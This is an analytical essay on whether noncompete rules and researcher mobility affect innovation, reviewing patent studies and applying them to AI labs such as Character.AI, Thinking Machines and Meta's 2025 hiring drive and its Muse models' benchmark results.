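Johnson and colleagues tested it by looking at technologies instead of states. Inventors in each field cluster in particular places, so a change in one state's law affects some fields much more than others. They measured the exposure of technology *c* as:

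$$\Delta X_c = \sum_s w_{c,s}\,\Delta E_s$$

The weight *w* is the share of the technology's patents that came from state *s* in the preceding years. If 40 percent of a technology's patents came from Ohio, and Ohio's score rose by 0.10 while no other state's score changed, the technology's exposure would rise by 0.04. If inventions had only moved from state to state, their nationwide total would have grown as fast in heavily exposed technologies as in others.

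The estimates imply that if every state tightened its rules on workers leaving by the typical amount, patents in the average technology would fall by 23 percent nationwide. That is more than the 18 percent fall within a single state, which suggests that tightening in one state also reduces patents in others. In a further test, a state's patents fell by 2.6 percent when rules tightened in other states where its companies had inventors, even though its own rules had not changed. Presumably, a company whose Ohio laboratory has fewer ideas has fewer to pass on to its laboratory in Texas.

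The test by technology assumes that fields clustered in states that tightened their rules were not already heading for slower growth. Johnson and colleagues compared technologies within the same broad field and accounted for how concentrated each technology was, which makes an existing slowdown a less likely explanation but cannot rule it out. Reinmuth and Rockall found no meaningful rise in inventors moving across state lines and, in their 2024 paper, hardly any effect on other states. The two teams disagree about whether neighboring states lose, but neither finds that they gain.

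### Fewer patents or fewer inventions?

A company that patents an invention has to publish it. When staff can't easily leave for a competitor, secrets are safer, so the company may choose to keep more inventions secret. The number of patents would then fall even if people invented just as much.

Johnson and colleagues first looked at drugs and medical devices, which competitors can take apart and copy, so companies patent nearly everything. Patents fell there too, although the estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. They also checked whether listed companies mention valuable trade secrets in their annual reports, and found almost no change. This second test is weak because about 87 percent of the reports in the sample already mentioned trade secrets, and it would not detect a company going from ten secrets to a hundred.

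Reinmuth and Rockall checked whether patents fell because companies were keeping more inventions secret. A manufacturing process is easier to hide than a product, which competitors can buy and study, so more secrecy should reduce process patents most. But the mix of product and process patents hardly changed. They also found that listed companies' productivity fell by about 6 percent in the five years after a typical tightening, and that patents fell first. The productivity result is useful evidence because productivity also reflects unpatented know-how.

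There is some evidence that companies do change what they patent. Johnson and colleagues cite Kang and Lee (2022), who found that companies in California shifted between patents and secrecy after noncompetes there became less enforceable. It is hard to say how much of the 13 to 18 percent is due to such choices, but they could explain all of it only if companies were hiding inventions on a large scale and this did not show up in any of these tests.

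Shi questioned whether citations measure a patent's quality or how far news of it has spread. If fewer people change jobs, fewer people at other companies may know about a patent, so it would receive fewer citations even if it were just as good. Reinmuth and Rockall preferred simple patent counts for this reason. In the Johnson study, simple counts also fell, though somewhat less than citation-weighted counts.

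The fall seems to extend beyond trivial patents. Johnson and colleagues found a larger effect on "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Reinmuth and Rockall found a fall of about 21 percent when they gave more weight to patents that cite little earlier work.

### Is movement really the reason?

The Johnson team's estimate of a 3.5 percent fall in inventors' moves is corrected for moves that patent records miss. A move appears in these records only if the inventor files another patent at the new company, so stricter rules that reduce patenting also hide moves. To measure this effect, the team simulated random moves at a constant rate of 8 percent a year and checked how many disappeared from the records after a law changed. Hidden moves accounted for about two thirds of the apparent fall in mobility. The remaining 3.5 percent fall just misses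 the usual standard of statistical significance. Separate census data on all workers in high-technology industries show a fall of about the same size, which is clearly significant.

A 3.5 percent fall in moves looks too small to cause a 16 percent fall in patents, unless each move matters a great deal. Reinmuth and Rockall's estimate of a 31 percent fall in moves would make the link much easier to believe, but hidden moves may inflate their estimate.

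Two other findings from the Johnson study support a link between mobility and innovation. Across 19 technologies, excluding a few outliers, patents fell most where inventors' moves fell most. Both measurements come from the same patent records, so some of this match could be automatic. Patents that cite another American company also fell more than patents that do not, as expected if less know-how was passing between companies, but over the full ten years this difference could be due to chance. Reinmuth and Rockall likewise found that companies cited their own patents more and other companies' patents less.

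Stricter noncompetes could also reduce patents without slowing the spread of know-how. An inventor who can't join a competitor may take a job in another industry, where much of their skill is useless. Mueller (2022) found that inventors who changed industry because of a noncompete became 30 percent less productive, while those who changed industry freely became 16 percent more productive. If this mismatch explains the drop in patents, banning noncompetes would raise innovation even if recruits taught their new colleagues nothing.

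Freedom to leave may also increase innovation by letting workers start new companies. In the Johnson study, a typical tightening of noncompete rules reduced the opening of new establishments in high-technology industries by 3.1 percent and the jobs they created by 7.0 percent. Patents by start-ups fell about twice as much as patents by other companies. Reinmuth and Rockall found no significant effect on applications to start a business.

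### The case for noncompetes

Barnett and Sichelman mainly argue that companies may do less training and run fewer experiments, both of which are expensive, if they expect a competitor to hire away the people who gain the know-how. In the economic model in *Worker Mobility, Knowledge Diffusion, and Non-Compete Contracts* (2024), a noncompete lets the old employer demand a payment for letting the worker go, so that employer gets something for its research even when the worker leaves. But in the same model, noncompetes also lead to fewer new companies.

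Barnett and Sichelman favor the traditional approach of most states, in which judges look at each case and enforce a noncompete only if it is reasonable. In their view, the evidence available in 2020 was too weak to support a general ban. Many of the best-known studies relied on one or two law changes or on statistically fragile results.

Several studies point the other way, at least in part. Raffaele Conti (2014) looked at changes in Texas and Florida and found that companies took on riskier research projects once noncompetes became easier to enforce. In the medical device industry, Xiao (2022) found that stricter rules encouraged inventions that build on existing knowledge and discouraged those that depart from it. Carlino's result on mechanical patents is another example.

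The two large studies came out after Barnett and Sichelman's article, and Johnson and colleagues designed theirs partly to answer it. They used every law change rather than a selected few, and tested whether inventions had moved to other states. They also found that the incentive Barnett and Sichelman describe is real. When noncompetes became easier to enforce, listed companies increased their R&D spending relative to assets by about 10 percent, but the same companies produced far fewer patents. The extra spending might have had benefits that patents don't capture, but that is hard to reconcile with Reinmuth and Rockall's finding that productivity fell.

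Shi asked why so many companies want noncompetes if stricter ones hurt both start-ups and established companies. Johnson and colleagues suggest that each company may gain from holding on to its own staff, whatever its competitors do, even though all of them would invent more if none could. Suppose a company gains 2 by using noncompetes and its rival loses 3. Each of two rivals will then use them, and both will end up 1 worse off than if neither had. The same reasoning would explain why a lab might want noncompetes even though they slow its whole field.

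Another defense of noncompetes is that they protect secrets. *Clause and Effect*, by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, tested this with two competing finance firms. The experiment randomly varied whether about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters included a noncompete. Removing the noncompete raised movement between the firms by 36 to 52 percent, with no sign that more secrets leaked. But every contract also included a confidentiality agreement, and a freelance recruiter on a short contract probably knows nothing as valuable as a compute multiplier.

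Starr reviewed the evidence again in 2026 and concluded that noncompetes and their enforcement tend to lower innovation, and that less restrictive terms often seem to protect companies well enough. This fairly summarizes the research on American states, where the evidence is strongest for the direction of the effect, weaker for its size, and weakest for its cause.

### What carries over to AI labs

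California banned noncompetes before any of the frontier labs based there existed, so these labs have never gone through the kind of change that the estimates are based on. Johnson and colleagues left California and Washington out of their main sample because patenting in both states grew so fast in the 1990s that no other state offered a fair comparison. When they included both states, the effect was, if anything, larger.

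The results suggest that California would lose some innovation if its courts began to enforce noncompetes. They provide much less evidence on whether the labs would gain from more movement than they have now. The typical legal change was small, at 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a move from a complete ban to full enforcement lies far outside what either team observed. Reinmuth and Rockall limit their own conclusion to current levels of enforceability and accept that noncompetes might help at other levels.

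The evidence is more relevant to labs outside California, including Google DeepMind's British operation and AI groups at Microsoft and Amazon in Washington. Banning noncompetes, as Britain's government has considered, is the kind of change these studies link to more innovation. But the studies measured effects across whole economies with thousands of companies, while a British ban would free staff at one frontier lab. Many of them might go to labs in California, so the benefit could appear mostly in the United States.

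The best reason to expect a large effect in AI is Reinmuth and Rockall's finding that patents fell by 32 percent in younger fields, including much of modern software, compared with about 13 percent in older ones. People in a young field have had less time to write down what they know, so more of it leaves with them when they change jobs. But a young software industry usually has many companies far behind the best methods, and these companies have more to learn from a recruit than a frontier lab does.

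The effects on patents also took five to ten years to build up, while a training secret may be common knowledge within a year or two. A state's patent total includes inventions by both leaders and followers, so it can rise a lot without the state's most advanced company making its next breakthrough any sooner.

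## What is lost when researchers leave?

A state's patent total combines the gains of companies that hire people with the losses of the companies those people leave. Measuring the two separately tests the reallocation view more directly, because that view requires one employer's gain to match the other's loss. The two employers' combined capability rises if the new employer gains more than the old one loses, and falls if it gains less.

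### Both employers in Denmark and Sweden

Patent records miss many moves, but in Denmark and Sweden economists can link records of where everyone works to each firm's patent applications.

Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde (2014), in *Does the mobility of R&D labor increase innovation?*, studied all Danish firms that carried out R&D between 1999 and 2004. Firms that hired R&D workers applied for more patents, especially if the recruits came from firms that also patented. The old employer applied for more patents too, as long as the worker had left for a patenting firm. Overall, moves raised the combined patenting of the two employers. An earlier version, *Labor Mobility, Social Network Effects, and Innovative Activity* (2011), concluded that what the old employer learned from people who left outweighed the disruption and the lost knowledge.

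*Labor Mobility and Patenting Propensity* (2015), a post on the law blog Written Description, puts the average rise in patent applications at 30 percent but expresses doubt that labor mobility caused it. In a fast-growing field, firms poach from one another and patent more at the same time, so a former employer may do well despite the departures. Kaiser and his colleagues accounted for each industry's growth and used earlier moves to explain later patents, which weakens the objection. However, a narrow technology can boom within a slow-growing industry.

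Braunerhjelm, Ding and Thulin (2015), in *Does Labour Mobility Foster Innovation?*, ran a similar study on 21,662 Swedish firms from 2001 to 2008. They counted as R&D workers people in professional jobs with at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, agriculture or health. They then related each firm's patent applications to the share of its workforce that had recently joined or left, allowing for its size, capital, industry, region and earlier patenting. For a firm of 100 people, their estimates imply the following changes when one R&D worker joins or leaves:

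| Move by one R&D worker | Patent applications after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Joins from a patenting firm | +3.7% | +4.0% |
| Joins from a non-patenting firm | +0.5% (could be chance) | +1.1% |
| Leaves for a patenting firm | +0.7% (weak evidence) | +2.1% |
| Leaves for a non-patenting firm | −1.1% (weak evidence) | no change |

The figures for people who join are relative to an R&D worker who was already there. The new employer gains more than the old one, and sooner. Braunerhjelm and his colleagues suggest that people who leave need time to learn what their new employer knows before any of it can reach their old employer. The difference between the last two rows supports this explanation, since a firm that invents nothing has little to pass back. But patenting firms are also more common in growing fields, so Written Description's objection applies here too.

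The Swedish estimates probably understate the damage from a departure because they compare firms with the same number of current staff, and so measure the effect of losing someone and filling the vacancy. A firm with 80 employees, the Swedish average, can usually replace an engineer, but Google may not be able to replace Shazeer at any price. The estimates also leave out whatever Google loses while it looks for someone.

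### How knowledge gets back to the old employer

People who leave often stay friends with former colleagues and talk about work. The old employer may also pay more attention to a company once someone it respects has gone there. In *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010) looked for signs of knowledge flowing back to the old employer among 154 semiconductor firms. They used patents to find 450 moves by inventors between 1980 and 1994, and checked whether the old employer cited the new employer's patents more often in the five years after a move. They controlled for alliances between the two firms, the similarity of their technology, how often one had cited the other before, and hiring in the opposite direction, since a recruit from the other firm would bring its knowledge in person.

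Losing an inventor to a distant firm raised the old employer's citations of that firm by about 25 percent. The departure had no significant effect when the two firms were in the same metropolitan area, or in the same country outside the United States. Averaged over near and distant moves, at least as much knowledge flowed to the old employer as to the new one, measured by citations. The coefficients imply that the old employer's citations of the new one rose by about 12 percent, and the new employer's citations of the old one by about 8 percent.

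Corredoira and Rosenkopf argue that neighbouring firms already hear about each other's work in other ways. They quote an executive at the chipmaker National Semiconductor, who said of Silicon Valley that "everybody knows everybody because at one time or another everyone worked together." Similarly, in the Swedish results, the old employer's gain two years after someone left for a patenting firm was about two and a half times as large if that firm was in another region.

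New contacts also seem to explain the results of *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity* (Sharoni, 2023), which followed about 300,000 American inventors, including 49,902 who moved to another part of the country. The movers' former co-inventors who stayed behind went on to file about 9 percent more patents a year than similar inventors whose collaborators had not moved. The share of these co-inventors with a collaborator in the mover's new location rose from 4.4 to 19.6 percent. Those who had already worked with someone there showed no significant gain in patents. However, some of the moves were between offices of the same company, where inventors had no reason to keep secrets from former colleagues.

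Frontier labs in California resemble the neighbouring chip firms. Their researchers have worked together before, so one more departure is unlikely to create new connections. Chip inventors could also read each other's patents, so they only needed a friend to hint at which ones mattered. But AI labs don't publish their most important training methods, and a researcher who described them to a former colleague would be giving away the new employer's trade secrets. The old lab probably still learns something, such as which research directions a rival takes seriously, but much less than the chip or Scandinavian studies would suggest. A move from Google DeepMind in London to a lab in San Francisco is more likely to create a new connection.

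### Star analysts who changed banks

The reallocation view also assumes that people are about as productive in their new jobs as in their old ones. If a researcher contributes 10 units of work at one lab and only 8 at the next, 2 units are lost overall.

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) measured this kind of loss among stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. The study followed 1,052 analysts who had appeared in a magazine's annual ranking of the best in each industry. They worked at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Analysts are a good group to test because little else changes when they move. Most stay in New York, cover the same industry and serve the same clients. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85 percent said that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

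Yet 46 percent of the analysts did poorly in the year after they changed banks. Performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later. Analysts who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one did worst. Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years, then caught up with analysts who had stayed. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a later journal article, reports no significant short- or long-term decline among those who moved to a stronger bank or took teammates with them.

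Groysberg and his colleagues conclude that much of a star's performance comes from the bank. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch spent three days getting information that an assistant there could have found in less than an hour. But the ranking came from a poll of clients, who also judged how accessible and responsive analysts were, so some may have dropped in the ranking because they had less support, even though their analysis was just as good. Others may have moved after an unusually good year that they could not have repeated anywhere. The analysts who brought a team may also have already been the strongest performers.

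A researcher at a frontier lab probably depends on the employer even more than an analyst does, because large experiments need thousands of chips and code that many colleagues wrote. Shazeer moved from Google to OpenAI, a lab with similar resources, so the closest comparison is with the analysts whose performance dipped for two years. Two years is a long time in AI, but the dip is in a person's own work and would not stop a recruit from telling new colleagues about a compute multiplier on the first day.

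Analysts fared worst when they moved from a big bank to a small one, which is comparable to leaving a frontier lab for a start-up with few chips. Returning to the big lab should reverse much of the damage, which may be one reason so many founders of Thinking Machines went back to OpenAI. Labs that hire stars may not keep them long enough to benefit. About 36 percent of the analysts left their new banks within three years, and another 29 percent left in the next two years.

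### What the death of a co-inventor costs

A resignation is a poor test of what a team loses, because people often resign when a project is already going badly. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) instead studied early deaths, which are usually unrelated to how the work is going. They used American tax and patent records to identify 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, and paired each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared the careers of the deceased inventors' former collaborators with those of the living inventors' former collaborators, around 14,000 people in each group.

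Eight years after their colleague's death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4 percent less than the comparison group, and their citation-weighted patents were down by 15 percent. If the survivors had only needed a few months to finish a project without their colleague or find a replacement, the gap would have closed long before then.

Jaravel and his colleagues traced most of the loss to work that the surviving inventor and the deceased would have done together. The decline was larger for close collaborators, and much smaller when the researchers excluded patents the two had shared. People at the same firm who had never invented anything with the deceased saw no similar decline, so the death had not disrupted the firm as a whole. The evidence also suggests that a partnership becomes more valuable over time. A surviving inventor could in principle find an equally compatible partner,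 but could not quickly replace years of learning how to work together.

Some know-how belongs to a team, and no member can take it to a new employer alone. Two researchers who have trained several models together may know whose hunches to trust when the loss suddenly jumps, and which checks the other tends to skip. If one of them leaves, that knowledge is of little use to either lab.

Unlike a resignation, a death ends all contact. The inventors in Sharoni's study, whose collaborators had only moved away, did better afterwards, partly because they could keep working with those collaborators. A move to a rival AI lab is probably closer to a death. The two researchers may still meet, but their employers won't let them train a secret model together, and most of the value came from joint work. But people who change labs every year or two have had less time to build a partnership.

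### One researcher or a whole team

Ten researchers who have worked together for years form 45 pairs. If one of them leaves, nine pairs break up and 36 remain. If five leave together for the same lab, 25 pairs break up, and each lab has 10 intact. If all ten go, no pair breaks up, but their old lab is left with only the code and the documents.

When a whole team moves, the new lab gains almost exactly what the old one loses, so this is the closest thing to pure reallocation. Know-how has a better chance of spreading when a researcher leaves alone, but the move breaks up partnerships, and the researcher's own work probably suffers for a while.

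The evidence favors hiring the whole team if a lab wants results soon. The analysts Groysberg studied kept up their performance when colleagues moved with them. Similarly, *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, found that American inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt, but those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. However, a team that keeps to itself may teach its new colleagues less, and the hiring lab could lose everything the team brought if the whole group leaves.

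Group departures threaten the old employer most. Corredoira and Rosenkopf cite research on Silicon Valley law firms showing that when partners left for a rival, their old firm became less likely to survive and the rival became more likely to survive. Dutch accounting firms were also more likely to fail after losing people, particularly when a group left for a firm nearby. Unlike lawyers and accountants, however, AI researchers mostly don't take clients with them. An AI lab's customers would have no reason to leave until the lab had lost enough know-how to make its next model worse.

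### Thinking Machines after its co-founders left

In January 2026 Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz all left Thinking Machines for OpenAI, a larger company in the same city. This was the kind of loss that was most dangerous for the accounting firms. Unlike the colleagues they left behind, the three could resume old partnerships at OpenAI and had more computing power there, so Groysberg's results would predict little or no dip in their work.

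Axios points out that research programs depend on trust and stable teams, and that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. It also notes that labs repeatedly pay to recruit or retain the same small group of people. These warnings are general, and Axios does not name a project at Thinking Machines that the departures delayed.

The company's short history makes the damage hard to measure. It released its first product, Tinker, a tool for adapting existing models to new tasks, in October 2025. Tulloch left the same month, so there is almost no record from before the departures to compare with what came after. The company kept growing quickly, and its new recruits brought their own know-how, but they could not replace the founders' experience of working together, some of which went back to their years at OpenAI.

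A lab's size probably matters too. In Jaravel's study, the harm fell on close collaborators, not on the rest of the firm. One person's close collaborators are a tiny fraction of the staff at a lab with thousands of employees, but they may have been most of the company at Thinking Machines when it was a small start-up.

### Character.AI after Google hired its leaders

Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI removed more of the company's expertise in a day than Thinking Machines lost in its first year. About 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees reportedly went to Google with Shazeer and de Freitas, and most of them had worked on training models. Character.AI kept its app, its users and the rest of its staff.

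The company said at the time that it would make more use of language models built by others. That autumn its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the *Financial Times* that it had stopped competing to build large models because training them had become too expensive. Losing the people who knew how to train them can only have made that decision easier. But the expense may also be why the founders accepted Google's offer. If so, they left partly because the company was already falling behind. Jaravel and his colleagues studied deaths instead of resignations to avoid this problem.

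The deal fits the reallocation view well as far as model training goes. Google gained a leader for Gemini, and one fewer company was training its own large models. Character.AI's users probably lost less, since the company could run its chatbots on other developers' models.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had also faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. He died that February, about six months before the Google deal, so the suit concerned the service as Shazeer and de Freitas had run it and would presumably have been filed even if they had stayed. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which shut out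 some of its keenest users.

In December 2026, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Google had reportedly paid about 80 times as much two years earlier for a licence and the people who came with it. Some of that difference reflects the value of the team, but the lawsuits and the loss of younger users also lowered the price by an unknown amount.

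## What did Meta gain from its 2025 hiring drive?

Character.AI gave up training large models after Google hired the people who knew how. Meta, by contrast, had money and chips in 2025, but its models had fallen behind, so it hired experts from its rivals to catch up. This is the closest thing to a test of how hiring affects frontier AI development, because Meta recruited many people within weeks and outsiders scored its models before and after. But Meta changed much else about its AI work at the same time, which makes the effect of hiring hard to isolate.

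### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Abdullahi (2026), in *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*, writes that the models bored developers and led to accusations of benchmark gaming. Meta had sent a special conversational version of Maverick to LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, and it ranked second. The public version later ranked 32nd.

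Some critics also accused Meta of training on the test questions, which one of its executives denied (Fortune, 2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had fudged the results a little. He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved.

Maverick scored 18 and Scout scored 13 on the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from several benchmarks. Neither was a reasoning model, one trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model seven months earlier, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a method for training one in January 2025.

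Meta was shorter of experienced people than of chips, so a chip shortage does not explain Llama 4's weaknesses well. It had lost most of the researchers who wrote its first Llama paper. Zuckerberg had said that Meta would own about 350,000 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2024, one of the largest stocks in the world.

### Whom Meta hired

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. On June 30, Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new division under Wang. His memo to staff named 11 other recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a voice start-up. The list included all four OpenAI researchers whose moves Reuters had been unable to verify.

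Between them, the recruits knew most stages of building a model:

- Shengjia Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4, and had led OpenAI's work on synthetic data, which is training material that models generate.
- Trapit Bansal had worked on reinforcement learning for OpenAI's reasoning models.
- Hongyu Ren had led a post-training group at OpenAI.
- Jiahui Yu had led OpenAI's perception team and, before that, co-led Gemini's work on images and other media.
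- Jack Rae had been a technical lead for Gemini's pre-training.
- Joel Pobar had worked at Anthropic on inference, the running of finished models.

Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai, computer vision researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office, joined Meta at about the same time. Several of the OpenAI recruits had built models together, so they kept some working partnerships that they would have lost by moving alone.

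In July, Zuckerberg made Zhao the new division's chief scientist. The *Financial Times* later reported that soon after arriving, before he got the title, Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI and had signed the paperwork to do so. He evidently cared about more than money. Axios likewise found that top researchers care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach.

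### The Muse models

Meta released the new division's first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) states that the division rebuilt the company's AI software and methods from the ground up in nine months. It describes the model as "small and fast by design" and says larger ones will follow.

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta's model of that name a score of 52, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The rise from the earlier model's 18 exaggerates what Meta gained from its recruits, because it compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, and DeepSeek's published method could have given Meta part of that improvement without any hiring. The rank is better evidence of the gain, since Meta's previous models had disappointed almost everyone and this one was among the five best that Artificial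 Analysis had tested.

Meta then released three updates in five months and a larger series, Muse Wonder, in October. The scores below can be compared only within a row, because Artificial Analysis kept making its index harder. Muse Spark's score, for example, had fallen from 52 to 43 by August.

| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Best score from any lab | Labs ahead of Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
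| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | At least four |
| August 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 (limited preview) | 62 | 66 | Anthropic |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | Anthropic |
| November 9 | Muse Wonder | 44 | At least 58 | At least Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot |

Much of the improvement over the summer came in agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task. This had been one of Muse Spark's weaknesses. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 260 points higher than 1.1 on a test of realistic office work and ranked fifth among all the models tested, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

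Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported that Meta had reached the frontier. The generally available version tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released less than eight weeks earlier. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, almost immediately. Two days after the Muse Spark 1.3 results, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among labs, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

Meta did better still in October. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, three points above GPT-6 Astra and two below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Then, on October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder index, with 60 percent of its weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. The best model from any other company was Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50, so Muse Wonder Full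 was at least eight points behind the leader on the new index, compared with two on the old one.

Meta's standing fell within two weeks because the index changed, not because its models got worse. Meta may have prepared its models too closely for the kinds of task in the old index, as was suspected with Llama 4. Or the new index may give more weight to subjects where Meta is weaker, such as scientific research, which now counts for a quarter of the score. Muse Wonder Full still led one of the nine tests, on long professional documents.

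Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) argues that the company's newest models handle unfamiliar tasks well. Meta compared scores on tasks it had targeted in post-training with those on tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. This shows progress over Meta's earlier model but does not compare Meta with its rivals.

In November, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the standard Muse Wonder at 44 on the new index. So by the end of the year, Meta's models were far better than Llama 4 but clearly behind those of the three leading labs.

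### Ten times less computing power

Meta's most useful figure for judging the hires is about training efficiency. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), its technical post on the first Muse model, reports that the new methods reach the same capability as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. To test this, Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law (a curve that relates performance to training compute), and compared how much compute each set of methods needed to reach a given level.

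In Amodei's terms, the new methods amount to a compute multiplier of more than 10. Meta credits changes to the model's architecture, optimization (how training adjusts the model) and data selection. If the three had contributed equally, each would have been a multiplier of about 2.15, since 2.15 × 2.15 × 2.15 is roughly 10.

This figure measures how much each unit of computing achieves, so more chips in the final training run cannot explain it. Meta had acquired better know-how or better data. Recruits can carry knowledge of architecture, training settings and data mixtures in memory.

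Some of the improvement would have come anyway. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a typical lab would have cut the compute it needed by a factor of about 2.8 in the year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. Dividing Meta's tenfold gain by 2.8 leaves a factor of about 3.5 for its faster progress. The calculation is rough because Epoch's estimate has a wide margin of error and covers the years before 2024, and because Meta measured its gain using small models.

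A pace 3.5 times the normal one is unsurprising for a company that is catching up. Meta also reports that Muse Spark is much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison". Rivals keep their best base models private, so Meta almost certainly couldn't include them.

### What do the hires explain?

Muse Spark seems strong in some of the recruits' specialties, which may reflect their influence. Meta had hired Yu and the three vision researchers from Zurich, and the model came second of all models on a test of visual reasoning, with 80.5 percent against 82.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta also reports that its reinforcement learning now gives smooth, predictable gains, although the method is notoriously unstable at large scale. Bansal, Ren and others had done this kind of work at OpenAI, and the skill of keeping such training stable is mostly tacit.

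But the recruits' expertise only loosely matches Muse Spark's strengths. Meta had done respected computer vision research for a decade, and it needs computer vision for its smart glasses. The model was unremarkable at agentic tasks, even though another recruit, Ji Lin, had worked on OpenAI's Operator agent.

Several other things changed alongside the staff:

- **Computing power.** Meta's capital spending, mostly on servers and data centers, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data center that draws power on the scale of a gigawatt.
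- **Data.** Meta bought its stake in Scale AI and worked with more than 1,000 physicians on health data for Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) describes a separate unit, alongside Wang's, that was building what an internal memo called a "data engine".
- **Organization.** Zuckerberg sidelined the group behind Llama 4, and Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025.

Meta's announcements do not separate the contributions of people, chips and data to its results. Even with full access to Meta's records, separating them would be difficult because they depend on one another. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that the people he was recruiting asked for few subordinates and as many chips as possible, so many of them might not have come without the chips. Meta already had chips when it built Llama 4, but it lacked people who knew how to use them, and the model was disappointing.

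That history is the best argument that know-how mattered. Meta already had plenty of computing power in April 2025 and still fell behind, so something other than chips was holding it back. Better management could have been the answer, but most of the new managers were also recruits, including Wang from Scale and Zhao from OpenAI.

Other followers also caught up in 2026, which is the best argument against giving the recruits too much credit. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model scoring above 50 in July, up from two in early June. One was Moonshot, a Chinese company, whose Kimi K3 scored 57, compared with 51 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. As far as outsiders know, Moonshot did not hire a group of senior researchers from OpenAI. Its success suggests that a well-run lab could reach about the same level by other means, and that the hires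 may have saved Meta some months rather than given it something it could not have got otherwise. It does not prove that Meta could have managed without its recruits, since Meta's old team had already tried and had not caught up.

### Did OpenAI and Google slow down?

Under the reallocation view, Meta's gain was an equal loss for its rivals, so their models should have suffered. OpenAI lost the most people, at least ten including the Zurich researchers. Mark Chen, its research chief, told staff at the time that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something.

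OpenAI's releases show no sign that losing researchers to Meta set it back. It launched GPT-5 in August 2025, within two months of the departures. GPT-5.4 was ahead of Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind the leading model that July. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index.

Anthropic, which lost only one of the people named in Zuckerberg's memo, has led OpenAI for much of the second half of 2026. OpenAI's losses could be having a delayed effect, but the gap was one point in late October, and many other things affect which company leads in a given month.

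Google's record is more uneven. It released Gemini 3, which led many rankings, in November 2025, well after Rae and his colleague Pei Sun had gone to Meta. By early September 2026, three months after Shazeer and Jumper announced they were leaving, Google had fallen to seventh among labs. Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place on October 28 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Such a quick fall and recovery probably reflects the timing of each company's model releases. It is also too early to judge the effect of the mid-2026 departures, because Shazeer may well have helped plan the models Google released that autumn.

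The record rules out a loss anywhere near as large as Meta's gain, but not a smaller one. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether its full team would have finished GPT-5 in June. The damage may also have been limited to close collaborators, as in Jaravel's study, and never have shown up in a ranking.

### Recruits who soon left

Axios reports that several of Meta's prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, who had both worked at OpenAI before, went back within about a month. They could have told OpenAI whom Meta was hiring and what it planned to build, but Meta had hardly begun rebuilding, so they had few results to pass on.

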